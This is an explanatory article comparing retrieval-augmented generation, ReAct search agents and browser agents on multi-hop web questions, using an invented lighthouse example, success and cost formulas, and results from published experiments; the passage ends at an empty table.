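# Retrieval-augmented generation, ReAct search agents and browser agents on multi-step web questions

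## How the three kinds of system answer a question

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. When it answers a factual question from that training alone, without searching, it is called a closed-book model. Its knowledge stops at some date, and it may give a fluent but false answer. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to fix both weaknesses by connecting models to outside text, and three designs are now common. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search runs first and the model answers from the passages found. In a ReAct agent, the model decides what to search for, reads the results, opens pages and continues until it has an answer. A browser agent operates a real web browser, clicking, typing and scrolling much as a person would.

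The differences matter most when a system must find some pieces of evidence before it can look up others. An invented example is the question *At what time does the maritime museum open on Sundays in March, in the town where the designer of the Veldry Point lighthouse was born?* Answering it takes three steps, or hops. The system must find the lighthouse's designer (Edda Marlow), then her birthplace (Tarnmouth), then the opening time of the museum there (11 a.m.).

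Neither Marlow nor Tarnmouth appears in the question. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call an unnamed link like this a "bridge entity". Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, which requires first identifying him as Thom Yorke. They classified 100 questions from their data set by hand and found that 42% had this chained form.

The example's one contrived feature is that the museum's website shows its opening times only after the visitor picks a month from a menu. This favours the browser agent, and many real questions involve nothing like it.

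### Plain RAG: one search, then an answer

To set up plain RAG, a developer gathers documents, cuts them into passages and stores the passages in an index, a structure built for fast lookup. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. BM25, the standard older retriever, scores a passage higher for each word it shares with the query, and rare words count more than common ones. Dense retrieval uses a trained network to turn the query and passages into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how similar the lists are, so "lighthouse designer" can match "engineer of the light station".

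Many systems combine the two and add a re-ranker. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) tested one configuration in which the combined search retrieves 100 candidate passages, a second model rescores each one against the query, and the system keeps the top five. The program then pastes those passages and the question into a prompt, and the model writes its answer. On the live web, a commercial search engine can replace the index and retriever.

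The retriever receives the lighthouse question exactly as the user typed it. Suppose it returns five passages. One, from an article on Veldry Point, gives Edda Marlow as the designer. The other four describe maritime museums in towns other than Tarnmouth, with their Sunday hours. The Tarnmouth museum's page shares "maritime museum" and "Sundays" with the query, but so do the pages of every other maritime museum, and the query doesn't include "Tarnmouth", the one word that would single it out. Dense retrieval has much the same problem because nothing in the wording points to one town over another. The model now has the answer to the first hop but not to the other two. It cannot search again, so it can only abstain (decline to answer), guess from memory, or copy an opening time from the wrong museum.

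The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their generator, a model with 400 million parameters, read the question joined to one passage at a time. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the top k passages z:

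p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes the question. On Natural Questions, which has mainly single-hop questions, their system got 44.5% exactly right, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison. Some of that score came from the generator's memory, since the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Most present-day systems skip the joint training and put all the passages into one prompt, which lets the model combine facts from two of them.

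Combining passages does not help if the search never retrieves the right one. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) proposed alternating reasoning with retrieval to address this problem. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, the program uses that sentence as the next query, and the model uses the new passages to write the next sentence. In the example, the first round would produce something like "Edda Marlow designed the Veldry Point lighthouse", and a search on that sentence has a fair chance of finding her biography. This method, called iterative RAG, can follow a chain of facts, but a fixed program runs the rounds, and the model does not choose among tools.

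### The ReAct loop and the search-and-visit agent

A system becomes an agent when the model makes those choices itself. In an early example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser built on the Bing search engine. At each step, the model received a text summary of its current state, including the question and the text at its current place on the page, and issued one of a few commands: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or end. Browsing stopped when the model chose to end or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotations. The model then wrote its answer from the quotations. It had learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The questions mostly asked for paragraph-length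 explanations, so this result is little evidence of how well the model could answer questions that require a chain of facts.

A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) obtained a related behaviour by prompting alone, with six worked examples for HotpotQA. The model repeats a loop of thought, action and observation. A thought is reasoning that the model writes out before acting, and an observation is the text or image that a tool returns after an action. Formally, the agent at step t has a context c<sub>t</sub> containing all its earlier actions and observations, and it picks its next action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. Anything the model picks from L is a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but joins the context for the next step.

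A search-and-visit agent runs this loop with two tools. One sends a query to a search engine, and the other opens a page as text. The full record of the agent's work on one question is called a trajectory. A trajectory for the lighthouse question might run as follows.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The designer comes first. | Search: "Veldry Point lighthouse designer" | A snippet gives Edda Marlow. |
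| 2 | Now her birthplace. | Search: "Edda Marlow engineer born" | A link to a biography; the snippet breaks off too early. |
| 3 | The page should have it. | Visit the biography | "Born in Tarnmouth, the daughter of a pilot." |
| 4 | Now the museum. | Search: "Tarnmouth maritime museum opening times March" | A link to the museum's page for visitors. |
| 5 | Check the Sunday hours. | Visit the museum's page | Address, ticket prices, and "Choose a month to see opening times". |
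| 6 | The times are missing; try elsewhere. | Search: "Tarnmouth museum Sunday hours" | A tourist listing from an earlier year: 10 a.m. |

The agent completes the second hop, where plain RAG failed, because its second search can use the name found by the first. It fails at the third hop because the correct time appears only after using a menu. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static information, which a single page load delivers, from dynamic information, which appears only after some interaction or as the page loads more content. Search and visit are enough for static information but give limited access to dynamic information. At step 6 the agent may abstain or give the wrong answer, 10 a.m., from the outdated tourist listing. If the listing had been up to date, the agent would have been right without using the menu.

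Visit tools also differ in how they handle long pages. Li and colleagues note that a single page can easily exceed 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while many agents can hold 128,000 or 256,000 in total. Some visit tools therefore cut long pages short, and others extract only the text relevant to a stated goal. With either method, the agent may not see everything on the page.

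The loop needs a stopping rule. Yao and colleagues gave their model a "finish" action and limited it to seven steps on HotpotQA. McCleary and Ghawaly use a tool named ready_to_answer and limit the number of searches, removing the search tool from the agent's list once it reaches that limit. Such rules are part of the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and limits, so two agents with the same model but different scaffolds are different systems.

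In the original ReAct tests on HotpotQA, Google's PaLM-540B model gave exactly the reference answer on 27.4% of questions when it used ReAct. It scored 25.7% when it searched without writing out its thoughts, and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory without searching. The highest score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct and, if it ran out of steps, taking a majority vote among 21 separate attempts at reasoning from memory. That vote on its own scored 33.4%.

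The tool partly explains this. It returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article if the model gave the correct title, and otherwise a list of similar titles. Yao and colleagues deliberately made it weak so that the model would have to use explicit reasoning to retrieve information. Their better evidence for the loop comes from 200 trajectories they labelled by hand. Invented facts or reasoning steps accounted for 56% of failures when the model used reasoning alone, and none when it used ReAct. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

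*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's gains in AlfWorld, a text game, to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. This objection applies more to the prompting method than to the loop of thought and action, which later agents have kept, often without worked examples.

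### What a browser agent sees and does

A browser agent can run the same loop, but it observes the state of a live page and acts on it as a user would. Developers present the page to the agent as raw HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. The raw HTML is complete but very long. The accessibility tree is a shorter version of the page's structure that gives each element's role (such as link), text and properties (*WebArena*, 2023). *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents a common toolkit that supplies all three forms and lets an agent click by element identifier or screen coordinates.

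For example, in the text-based set-up in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the model receives four things at each step: the user's instruction, its last action with any error message, the current address, and an accessibility tree reduced to visible, clickable elements. Each element has a short identifier such as a51. If the input exceeds the limit of 26,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts.

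On the lighthouse question, the browser agent must first use clicks and keystrokes to do what the search-and-visit agent did with tool calls. It opens a search engine, types the query about the designer, presses Enter and reads the results. It types a second query, presses Enter, clicks on Marlow's biography and scrolls to the birthplace. Then it goes back, types a query for the Tarnmouth museum, presses Enter and clicks on the museum's page. The browser agent takes eleven actions to reach that page, compared with five for the search-and-visit agent, and each action returns another observation that adds to the reading and the cost.

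The browser agent's ability to operate the page helps here. One line of the tree lists a51 as a drop-down menu labelled "Month", set to January. The agent selects March in a51, and the page loads a new timetable. The next observation contains "Sunday 11:00–16:00", so the agent answers 11 a.m.

An agent with only a screenshot would have to find the menu in the picture, give the coordinates of a point inside it, and then do the same for "March" in the list that opens. A click slightly too high could select February. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also compared the intermediate forms, including screenshots with a numbered label over each clickable element. Changing only the form of observation and action changed one model's success rate by more than 30 percentage points, so a description of a browser agent is incomplete without that detail.

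Some designs use both screenshots and HTML. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tests one such agent, SeeAct, which looks at a screenshot, describes the next action in words, and then matches that description to an element in the page's HTML. The paper also introduces SPA, a variant of SeeAct that adds a running plan and a memory buffer. SPA has shortcuts for going back, opening a given address and sending a query straight to a search engine, which would have saved the browser agent above several of its eleven actions.

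### A ladder of systems, and the trouble with the word "RAG"

These designs can be ordered so that the model first gains control over its searches and then reaches more of the web. This order also includes a design not yet described, the search-only agent, which chooses its own queries but cannot open a page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses one in its main experiments. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of each of five documents, and the agent cannot read further.

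| Rung | Who chooses the next step | What the model can read | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model | There is none | The question only | Parametric-only model |
| Plain RAG | There is none after one search | The top passages | Naive, static or traditional RAG |
| Iterative RAG | A fixed program | Passages from several rounds | Interleaved or multi-step retrieval |
| Search-only agent | The model | Search results, often cut short | Agentic RAG, retrieval-augmented model, deep research agent |
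| Search-and-visit agent | The model | Search results and pages as text | Information-seeking agent, deep research agent |
| Text browser | The model | A live page as text, before and after each interaction | Web agent, browser-use agent |
| Screenshot browser | The model | A live page as an image, sometimes with text | Web agent, computer-use agent |

The last column causes real confusion, but surveys agree on a broad division. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "traditional" RAG for fixed, one-shot retrieval and "agentic" RAG for systems in which the model controls when, what and how to retrieve. *SoK* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on whether a planner governs the tool calls. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also separates agents that search through a programming interface from agents that explore with a browser.

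*A-RAG* (2026) sets three stricter tests: the model chooses its own strategy, it adapts the number of rounds, and each tool call depends on earlier observations. A-RAG is the only method in the paper's comparison that passes all three, but this is less impressive because the same people designed both the tests and the method.

Individual experiments use these terms more loosely. McCleary and Ghawaly's "agentic RAG" is a search-only agent. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares agentic RAG with "Enhanced" RAG, a pipeline with added routing and re-ranking, so its baseline is stronger than plain RAG. The "retrieval-augmented" models in AssistantBench call Google Search as a tool, as ReAct agents do, so their scores don't measure plain RAG.

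*WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists a naive RAG pipeline under "RAG systems" in the same table as commercial assistants such as Kimi and Tongyi, whose searches may involve rewriting, routing and re-ranking. The paper's own agent "clicks" by choosing an address from a list of links taken from the page's code. It belongs with the search-and-visit agents, although it starts from a given website and has no search tool. WebGPT belongs there too, despite the word "browser" in its paper's title, because it could follow links and scroll but could not fill in a form.

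To tell which of the three kinds of system a "RAG" score describes, a reader therefore has to find out how many searches the system ran, what chose them, and whether the system could open a page.

### The question sets

Most of the evidence on how the three kinds of system compare comes from five question sets. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. A system either searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles or receives ten paragraphs, including the two needed to answer the question. GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for a general assistant at three levels of difficulty. Some come with an attached file, such as a spreadsheet or an image, and none require any action on websites beyond clicking. WebWalkerQA (Wu and colleagues) has 680 questions in Chinese and English whose answers lie several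 links deep in a given website.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's makers confirmed that existing models, including ChatGPT with browsing, could not solve them. AssistantBench has 214 tasks modelled on errands that take a person at least several minutes online, such as finding a gym near a given place with an early enough class. The answers are spread across 258 websites.

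## What arithmetic predicts about success and cost

Two short formulas account for much of the difference between the three kinds of system. One gives the chance of completing a chain of hops, and the other gives the amount of text an agent reads. The examples use real prices, but their accuracies and page lengths are invented round numbers.

### One search against a chain of hops

Plain RAG fails on the lighthouse question because the query lacks the word "Tarnmouth". As a rough estimate, if the pages of 200 maritime museums match the question equally well and four of the five results can be museum pages, Tarnmouth's page has a 4 in 200 (2%) chance of appearing, and the retriever must also return Marlow's biography. The retriever would have to return about 100 museum pages to give Tarnmouth's a 50% chance.

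A system that searches again can add "Tarnmouth" to a later query. If it gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all h hops right with probability p<sup>h</sup>. With p = 0.7, that is 0.34 for three hops and 0.17 for five.

More steps also leave room for retries. A hop with r tries fails only if every try fails, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>r</sup>. The chance of answering the whole question is therefore

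(1 − (1 − p)<sup>r</sup>)<sup>h</sup>

Allowing two tries per hop instead of one raises the chance of success on each hop from 0.7 to 0.91, and the chance of success on all three hops from 0.34 to 0.75. Allowing a third try per hop raises the three-hop chance to 0.92.

### How real agents break the assumptions

The retry formula holds only if the agent knows when a try has failed. If it notices only half its failures, one retry gives a chance of success per hop of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.805, and the chance over three hops is 0.52 instead of 0.75. The error from the outdated tourist listing in the lighthouse example is hard to notice because 10 a.m. is a plausible answer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR read failed runs and found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. They still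 struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information, and web research often involves both.

The formula also assumes that a second try is independent of the first. Suppose half of all questions have easy hops (p = 0.95) and half have hard ones (p = 0.45), so the average is still 0.7. With one try per hop, a system answers 47% of three-hop questions, more than the simple formula predicts, but a second try raises this only to 67%. Retries are rarely needed on the easy questions and often fail again on the hard ones.

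METR's data show this kind of clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Success at one hop may not be independent of success at the next. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied p<sup>h</sup> to METR's software tasks, treating each task as a series of equal subtasks with the same independent chance of failure. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR measured it at between a sixth and a quarter.

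Zhao shows that the curve cannot establish Ord's later conclusion that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. The same curve can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, or from a risk that rises during each task.

Zhao also tested whether a step is harder when it belongs to a longer task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop. The task was synthetic and involved no web search, but the result suggests that p may fall as an agent's context fills up.

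### The cost of rereading

An agent's context fills up quickly because the scaffold sends the model the whole trajectory again at every turn. Let s be the length of the fixed prompt (instructions, tool descriptions and question) and o the number of tokens that each turn adds, mostly the observation. The model reads s tokens on the first turn, s + o on the second, and s + (t − 1)o on turn t. Over T turns the total is

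Ts + oT(T − 1)/2

With s = 2,000, o = 3,000 and T = 20, the model processes 610,000 input tokens in total, although its last prompt is only 59,000 tokens long. A plain RAG call with a few passages might use 6,000, about a hundredth as many. Because the second term grows with the square of T, doubling the number of turns to 40 roughly quadruples the total, to 2.4 million.

Page length matters as much as the number of turns. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 25,000 for a large page of documentation. At o = 10,000, an agent reads about 1.94 million tokens over twenty turns, and its last prompt is 192,000 tokens long, which is too long if the agent's limit is 128,000.

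### Caching, summaries and parallel searches

Most of those 610,000 tokens are text the model has already processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed form of the start of a prompt and charges less for it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the reduced rate at roughly a tenth of the standard price, though the rate is lower for some new models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones, a twentieth of the price. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $0.15, the same ratio. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed $8 and $0.20, a fortieth.

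At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, the twenty-turn run costs $4.88 in input without caching. With caching, it costs $0.81, because the agent pays $10 per million to store each of its 59,000 distinct tokens once and $0.40 per million for the other 551,000 input tokens, which it rereads from the cache. Plain RAG costs about $0.05, so caching cuts the agent's input cost from about 100 times that of plain RAG to about 17 times.

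Measured savings have been about this large. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran web-search agents on research questions with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best caching setting for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%. Much of this saving came from a fixed system prompt of 10,000 tokens, five times the length assumed here. The prompt must match the cached text exactly, so a changing timestamp at the top loses the whole saving.

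Summarising old observations reduces the same cost by shortening the prompt. Suppose the scaffold keeps only the latest observation in full and replaces each older one with a 300-token summary, which the model writes in the same turn as its next action. Over twenty turns, the model then reads about 148,000 tokens instead of 610,000. But Lumer and colleagues warn that summarising or pruning old tool calls breaks the cache, since the prompt no longer matches what the provider stored. If the scaffold only adds new summaries after the old ones, it can still cache that part of the prompt.

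Parallel searches reduce the number of turns. An agent that runs 18 searches one at a time and then answers reads 551,000 tokens. If it runs them in nine pairs, it reads 290,000. The table compares these runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices.

| Run | Input tokens | Longest prompt | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, one call | 6,000 | 6,000 | $0.05 | No reuse |
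| 20 turns, 3,000 tokens each | 610,000 | 59,000 | $4.88 | $0.81 |
| The same, with old observations summarised | 148,300 | 10,400 | $1.40 | $0.78 |
| 18 searches in nine pairs, then an answer | 290,000 | 56,000 | $2.32 | $0.65 |
| 20 turns, 10,000 tokens each | 1,940,000 | 192,000 | $15.52 | $2.62 |

The costs cover input tokens and any output tokens used to write summaries. Once caching works, summarising saves only three cents on the shorter pages. Its main benefit is a short prompt, which keeps the agent within its context limit. However, a summary may leave out a fact that the agent needs for a later hop.

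An agent can pair searches only when neither depends on the other's result. The lighthouse agent cannot look up the Tarnmouth museum until it knows where Marlow was born. In *GAP*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to graph these dependencies before searching. Asked for the populations of the capitals of France and Germany, the model can look up both capitals at once and then both populations, taking two rounds instead of four.

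On HotpotQA, their agent averaged 1.78 turns, compared with 2.27 for AFM-RL-3B, a sequential agent built on the same base model. Their agent took 168 seconds to process a batch of questions, while AFM-RL-3B took 248, and accuracy was about the same (36.7% against 35.7%).

### Search fees, browser hosting and waiting time

In addition to token costs, OpenAI and Anthropic each charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and Google Cloud charges $14 after a free monthly allowance of 5,000. Ten searches therefore add 10 to 14 cents, which is small compared with the cost of an uncached run but noticeable compared with that of a cached one. OpenAI and Anthropic also bill the text of the results as input, and Anthropic counts it again in later turns, as the formula assumes. Google doesn't charge for input tokens that its search supplies.

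The cost of a browser agent comes mainly from the input its model reads. Hosting the browser adds little. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists $0.09 per browser hour beyond a monthly allowance, so a ten-minute session costs 1.5 cents, although running many browsers at once costs extra.

On the lighthouse question, the search-and-visit agent needs seven turns, counting its answer, and reads 77,000 tokens at the earlier values of s and o. The browser agent needs thirteen turns and reads 260,000 tokens, even if its observations are no longer than the search agent's. Anthropic's browser tools also add about 6,600 tokens of definitions to each request, which brings the total to about 346,000, though caching makes most of these tokens cheap.

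Waiting time depends more on the number of turns than on the number of tokens. If a model call takes five seconds and a tool call takes two, plain RAG answers in seven seconds and a twenty-turn agent in 138. Caching helps somewhat. Lumer and colleagues found that it shortened the wait for the first token of each response by 6% to 31%, depending on the model. Parallel searches help more because they remove whole turns. Waiting time has no fixed dollar value, so it makes sense to report it separately from the dollar cost.

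### Cost per correct answer, and the cost of one more

A cheap system that is usually wrong may be no bargain. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in a single number, the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer:

cost per correct answer = C / R

C is the average cost of an attempt, including outside fees such as search charges, and R is the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so its expected cost is C/R. Real attempts at the same question are not independent, and a user often can't tell which one succeeded. Over a set of different questions, C/R is better read as total spending divided by the number of correct answers.

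Wu, Zhao and colleagues use this measure to compare agents on HotpotQA, but they define C as input tokens plus output tokens, counted equally. This can reverse a ranking, because at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices an output token costs five times as much as an input token. An attempt with 50,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.44, while one with 20,000 input and 10,000 output tokens costs $0.56, despite using 21,000 fewer tokens.

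Even in dollars, cost per correct answer cannot settle which system to use, because it ignores the questions that the cheaper system leaves unanswered or gets wrong. To decide whether to move from system A to a more accurate and more expensive system B, a buyer needs a different ratio:

extra cost per extra correct answer = (C<sub>B</sub> − C<sub>A</sub>) / (R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)

The following costs and accuracies are invented. In the last column, each agent is compared with the system in the row above.

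| System | Cost per question | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer | Extra cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | $0.06 | 20% | $0.30 | |
| Search-and-visit agent | $0.90 | 60% | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| Browser agent | $3.00 | 66% | $4.55 | $35.00 |

Plain RAG has by far the lowest cost per correct answer. But if a correct answer is worth $5 to the user, the search-and-visit agent is the better choice, because it answers 40 more questions correctly per 100, and each additional correct answer costs $2.10. After costs, the user gains an average of $2.10 per question with the agent, compared with $0.94 with plain RAG.

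The browser agent's six additional correct answers cost $35 each, although its average of $4.55 per correct answer is below $5. It leaves the user only $0.30 better off per question. If a correct answer were worth $1, plain RAG would be the best of the three. The calculation treats wrong answers as harmless. Where they do damage, a system that abstains when unsure is worth more than one would judge from its accuracy alone.

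The same calculation applies to extra searches by a single agent. With GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, McCleary and Ghawaly measured 66.4% accuracy with one search allowed, 74.3% with two and 78.2% with three. They searched their own index, but if each search had cost one cent and the agent had always used its full allowance, the second search would have cost about 13 cents in fees per extra correct answer, and the third about 26 cents. This ratio is unstable when the difference in accuracy is small. If the browser agent's true advantage were three points instead of six, each of its extra correct answers would cost $70.

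## Experiments on fixed document collections

On the live web, two systems given the same question may receive different search results, and nobody knows beforehand which pages contain the answer. Researchers avoid both problems by having every system search the same fixed collection of documents. They can then change one part of the search procedure, such as the number of searches, and measure how accuracy changes. If they also know which documents contain the evidence, they can tell whether a system failed to find it or found it but failed to use it.

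### Raising the limit on searches

McCleary and Ghawaly ran this kind of test on six models. They kept the prompts, the retriever and the token limit the same, and allowed each model one, two, three or an unlimited number of searches. Every search returned five passages. The questions came from HotpotQA, TriviaQA (where a single document often contains the answer) and 2WikiMultihopQA (where the links between facts are more complicated). Each test used about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini was the model judge, a language model that marks answers right or wrong against a reference answer. McCleary and Ghawaly checked 600 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five.

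The table gives some of their results, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Question set | Model | One search | Two | Three | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | o4-mini | 70.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 3 14B | 48.2 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 30.6 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 54.4 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
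| TriviaQA | DeepSeek V3 | 54.5 | 64.8 | 71.1 | 86.0 |

On HotpotQA, a second search raised the accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 16 points, and a third added less than one point. This is roughly what one would expect, because HotpotQA questions are written from pairs of paragraphs. GPT-4.1-mini gained 24 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but its scores on TriviaQA differed by less than the sampling error of about three points either way.

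The contrast is less clear for other models. DeepSeek V3 gained 31 points on TriviaQA and o4-mini gained 10, although many of those questions have no second hop. The extra searches probably let these models recover from a poor query or a missed document, as the retry formula describes. Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may have the same cause.

Removing the search limit did not always help. DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B scored two to five points lower on HotpotQA with unlimited searches than with three. A model that keeps searching may use up its token allowance before it has worked out an answer.

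The one-search condition only approximates plain RAG, because the model writes its own query instead of sending the question as posed. The model may phrase the query better than the user did, but on the lighthouse question it might use its only search to find the designer and have none left for the museum. McCleary and Ghawaly note that they tested no fixed pipeline, so their figures measure how much further searches help an agent but don't show whether an agent does better than plain RAG.

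### Plain RAG against a ReAct agent

*FrugalRAG* (Java, Koundinyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparison. Its main aim was to train a small model to search less, but its baselines include a closed-book model, plain RAG and a ReAct agent, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. It adds a third set of chained questions, MuSiQue, which has two to four hops per question, and repeats the comparison with two dense retrievers, ColBERTv2 and E5. The scores are the percentage of answers that a model judge marked correct.

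| Retriever | System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closed-book model | 28.1 | 28.4 | 10.6 |
| ColBERTv2 | Plain RAG | 51.0 | 28.8 | 18.5 |
| ColBERTv2 | ReAct agent | 64.2 | 45.6 | 29.2 |
| E5 | Plain RAG | 45.5 | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| E5 | Iterative RAG | 45.6 | 30.5 | 20.6 |
| E5 | ReAct agent | 49.3 | 35.7 | 27.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, plain RAG, which searches once using the question as posed, did no better than the closed-book model. The ReAct agent scored 17 points higher than plain RAG with ColBERTv2 and seven points higher with E5, using only about three searches per question.

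The number of searches does not explain the whole gain. Iterative RAG also used a little over three searches per question, but its gain over plain RAG was less than three points on every set. On HotpotQA, it retrieved text containing the right answer for 66.9% of questions, compared with 52.5% for plain RAG and 63.4% for the ReAct agent. Iterative RAG still answered no more of these questions correctly than plain RAG, so this small model seems to have made poor use of the additional passages.

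The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because Java and colleagues used about 100 training examples to optimise its prompt but did not optimise the plain RAG baseline in this way. They also report that the optimised prompt made the agent search more. Part of the 13-point gain on HotpotQA with ColBERTv2 may therefore come from the prompt.

A search agent can learn when to stop. One agent was first trained to search widely, using 1,000 examples per question set, and then rewarded for stopping as soon as it had enough evidence. With ColBERTv2, it reached 68.5% on HotpotQA with 2.05 searches per question, compared with 64.2% and 2.76 searches for the untrained agent. On MuSiQue, it averaged 3.1 searches on two-hop questions, 3.9 on three-hop questions and 4.2 on four-hop questions, so a buyer does not have to pay for the longest chain of searches on every question.

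### An agent against a better pipeline

Plain RAG is a weak baseline, since a developer can improve a fixed pipeline without giving the model control. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, from January 2026, compares an agent with "Enhanced" RAG, which uses routing and re-ranking and rewrites each query. The four collections cover general questions, finance, English grammar and fact-checking, and none is a multi-hop set. Most of the tests scored document rankings instead of final answers, with 100 meaning that all the relevant documents came first.

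The agent scored higher in one test and the pipeline in another. With query rewriting, the agent averaged 55.6, the pipeline 52.8 and plain RAG 50.3. The agent could choose whether and how to rewrite, which helped most on general questions. In a second test, on two of the collections, the pipeline used its re-ranker and the agent could search again if it judged the results inadequate. The pipeline scored 49.5, plain RAG 45.5 and the agent 43.9.

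The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it got back were the same as before, so it behaved much like a one-search system with an added step for deciding whether to search again. On average, it used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time, and the paper reports that it cost up to 3.6 times as much. These results reasonably support trying a re-ranker before an agent when one good search can find the evidence, but they have little bearing on questions where the second query depends on the first result.

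### A growing collection and an agent without ranked search

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, studied how systems' scores change as the collection grows. They used 500 questions about a fictional company with 511,959 documents, including emails, chat threads, support tickets and meeting transcripts. From these documents they built 28 nested collections, each about 1.25 times the size of the last. The smallest has 1,144 documents, made up of those needed to answer the questions, a few hundred chosen to mislead, and two overview pages. The larger collections add only background documents, so any fall in a system's score comes from the difficulty of finding the same evidence among more documents.

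At every size, they compared plain RAG using BM25 with an agent that explored the company's raw files. Plain RAG received five passages. The agent could list a folder, find up to 30 files containing an exact string, or read the first 8,000 characters of a file, and it could make up to 80 model calls per question. Both used the model Qwen3.6-27B. The score, out of 100, combines correctness and completeness.

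In the smallest collection, plain RAG scored 74.7 and the raw-file agent 77.4, a difference within the margin of error. Plain RAG overtook the agent at around 10 million tokens of documents, and in the full collection of 601 million tokens it scored 50.5 to the agent's 30.7. Plain RAG used about 5,800 tokens per question, while the agent used 226,000 even in the smallest collection and more as the collection grew. In the full collection, the agent ran out of calls on 31% of questions.

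This agent had no ranked search, whereas a search-and-visit agent on the web starts with a search engine's ranking, so the result doesn't show that one search beats an agent. Searching for an exact string works in a small set of folders, but in half a million files a common phrase matches far more than 30 of them, and the tool doesn't indicate which to open.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on a sample of 150 questions. They kept the model, the loop and the limit of 80 calls, but replaced the file tools with BM25 search and a tool for reading documents. They also forced the agent's first query to be the original question. The agent therefore started with the same five passages as plain RAG, so any difference from plain RAG had to come from what the agent did next.

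| System | Score, smallest collection | Score, full collection | Model calls, full collection | Tokens per question, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
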